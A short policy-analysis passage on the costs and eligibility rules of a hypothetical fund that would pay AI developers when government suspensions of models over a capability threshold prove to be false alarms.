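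Compensating developers for false alarms could be expensive. If the government suspended ten models that each had a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, about nine of the suspensions would be false alarms, and at $50m for each one the fund would owe about $450m. The loss would occur even without a fund, and the payments would only spread it more widely. But if the money came from the Commerce Department's own budget, the Secretary would have a new reason not to suspend models. A cap on each payment would protect the fund but leave developers with much of the cost of a long delay.

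It would also be hard to decide who deserved payment, because often nobody can prove that a model had not crossed the threshold. The fund could pay whenever a retest cleared a model that the developer had not changed. A developer that fixed a real weakness during the suspension would then get nothing, and the fund could exclude any developer that had hidden information from the first evaluator.
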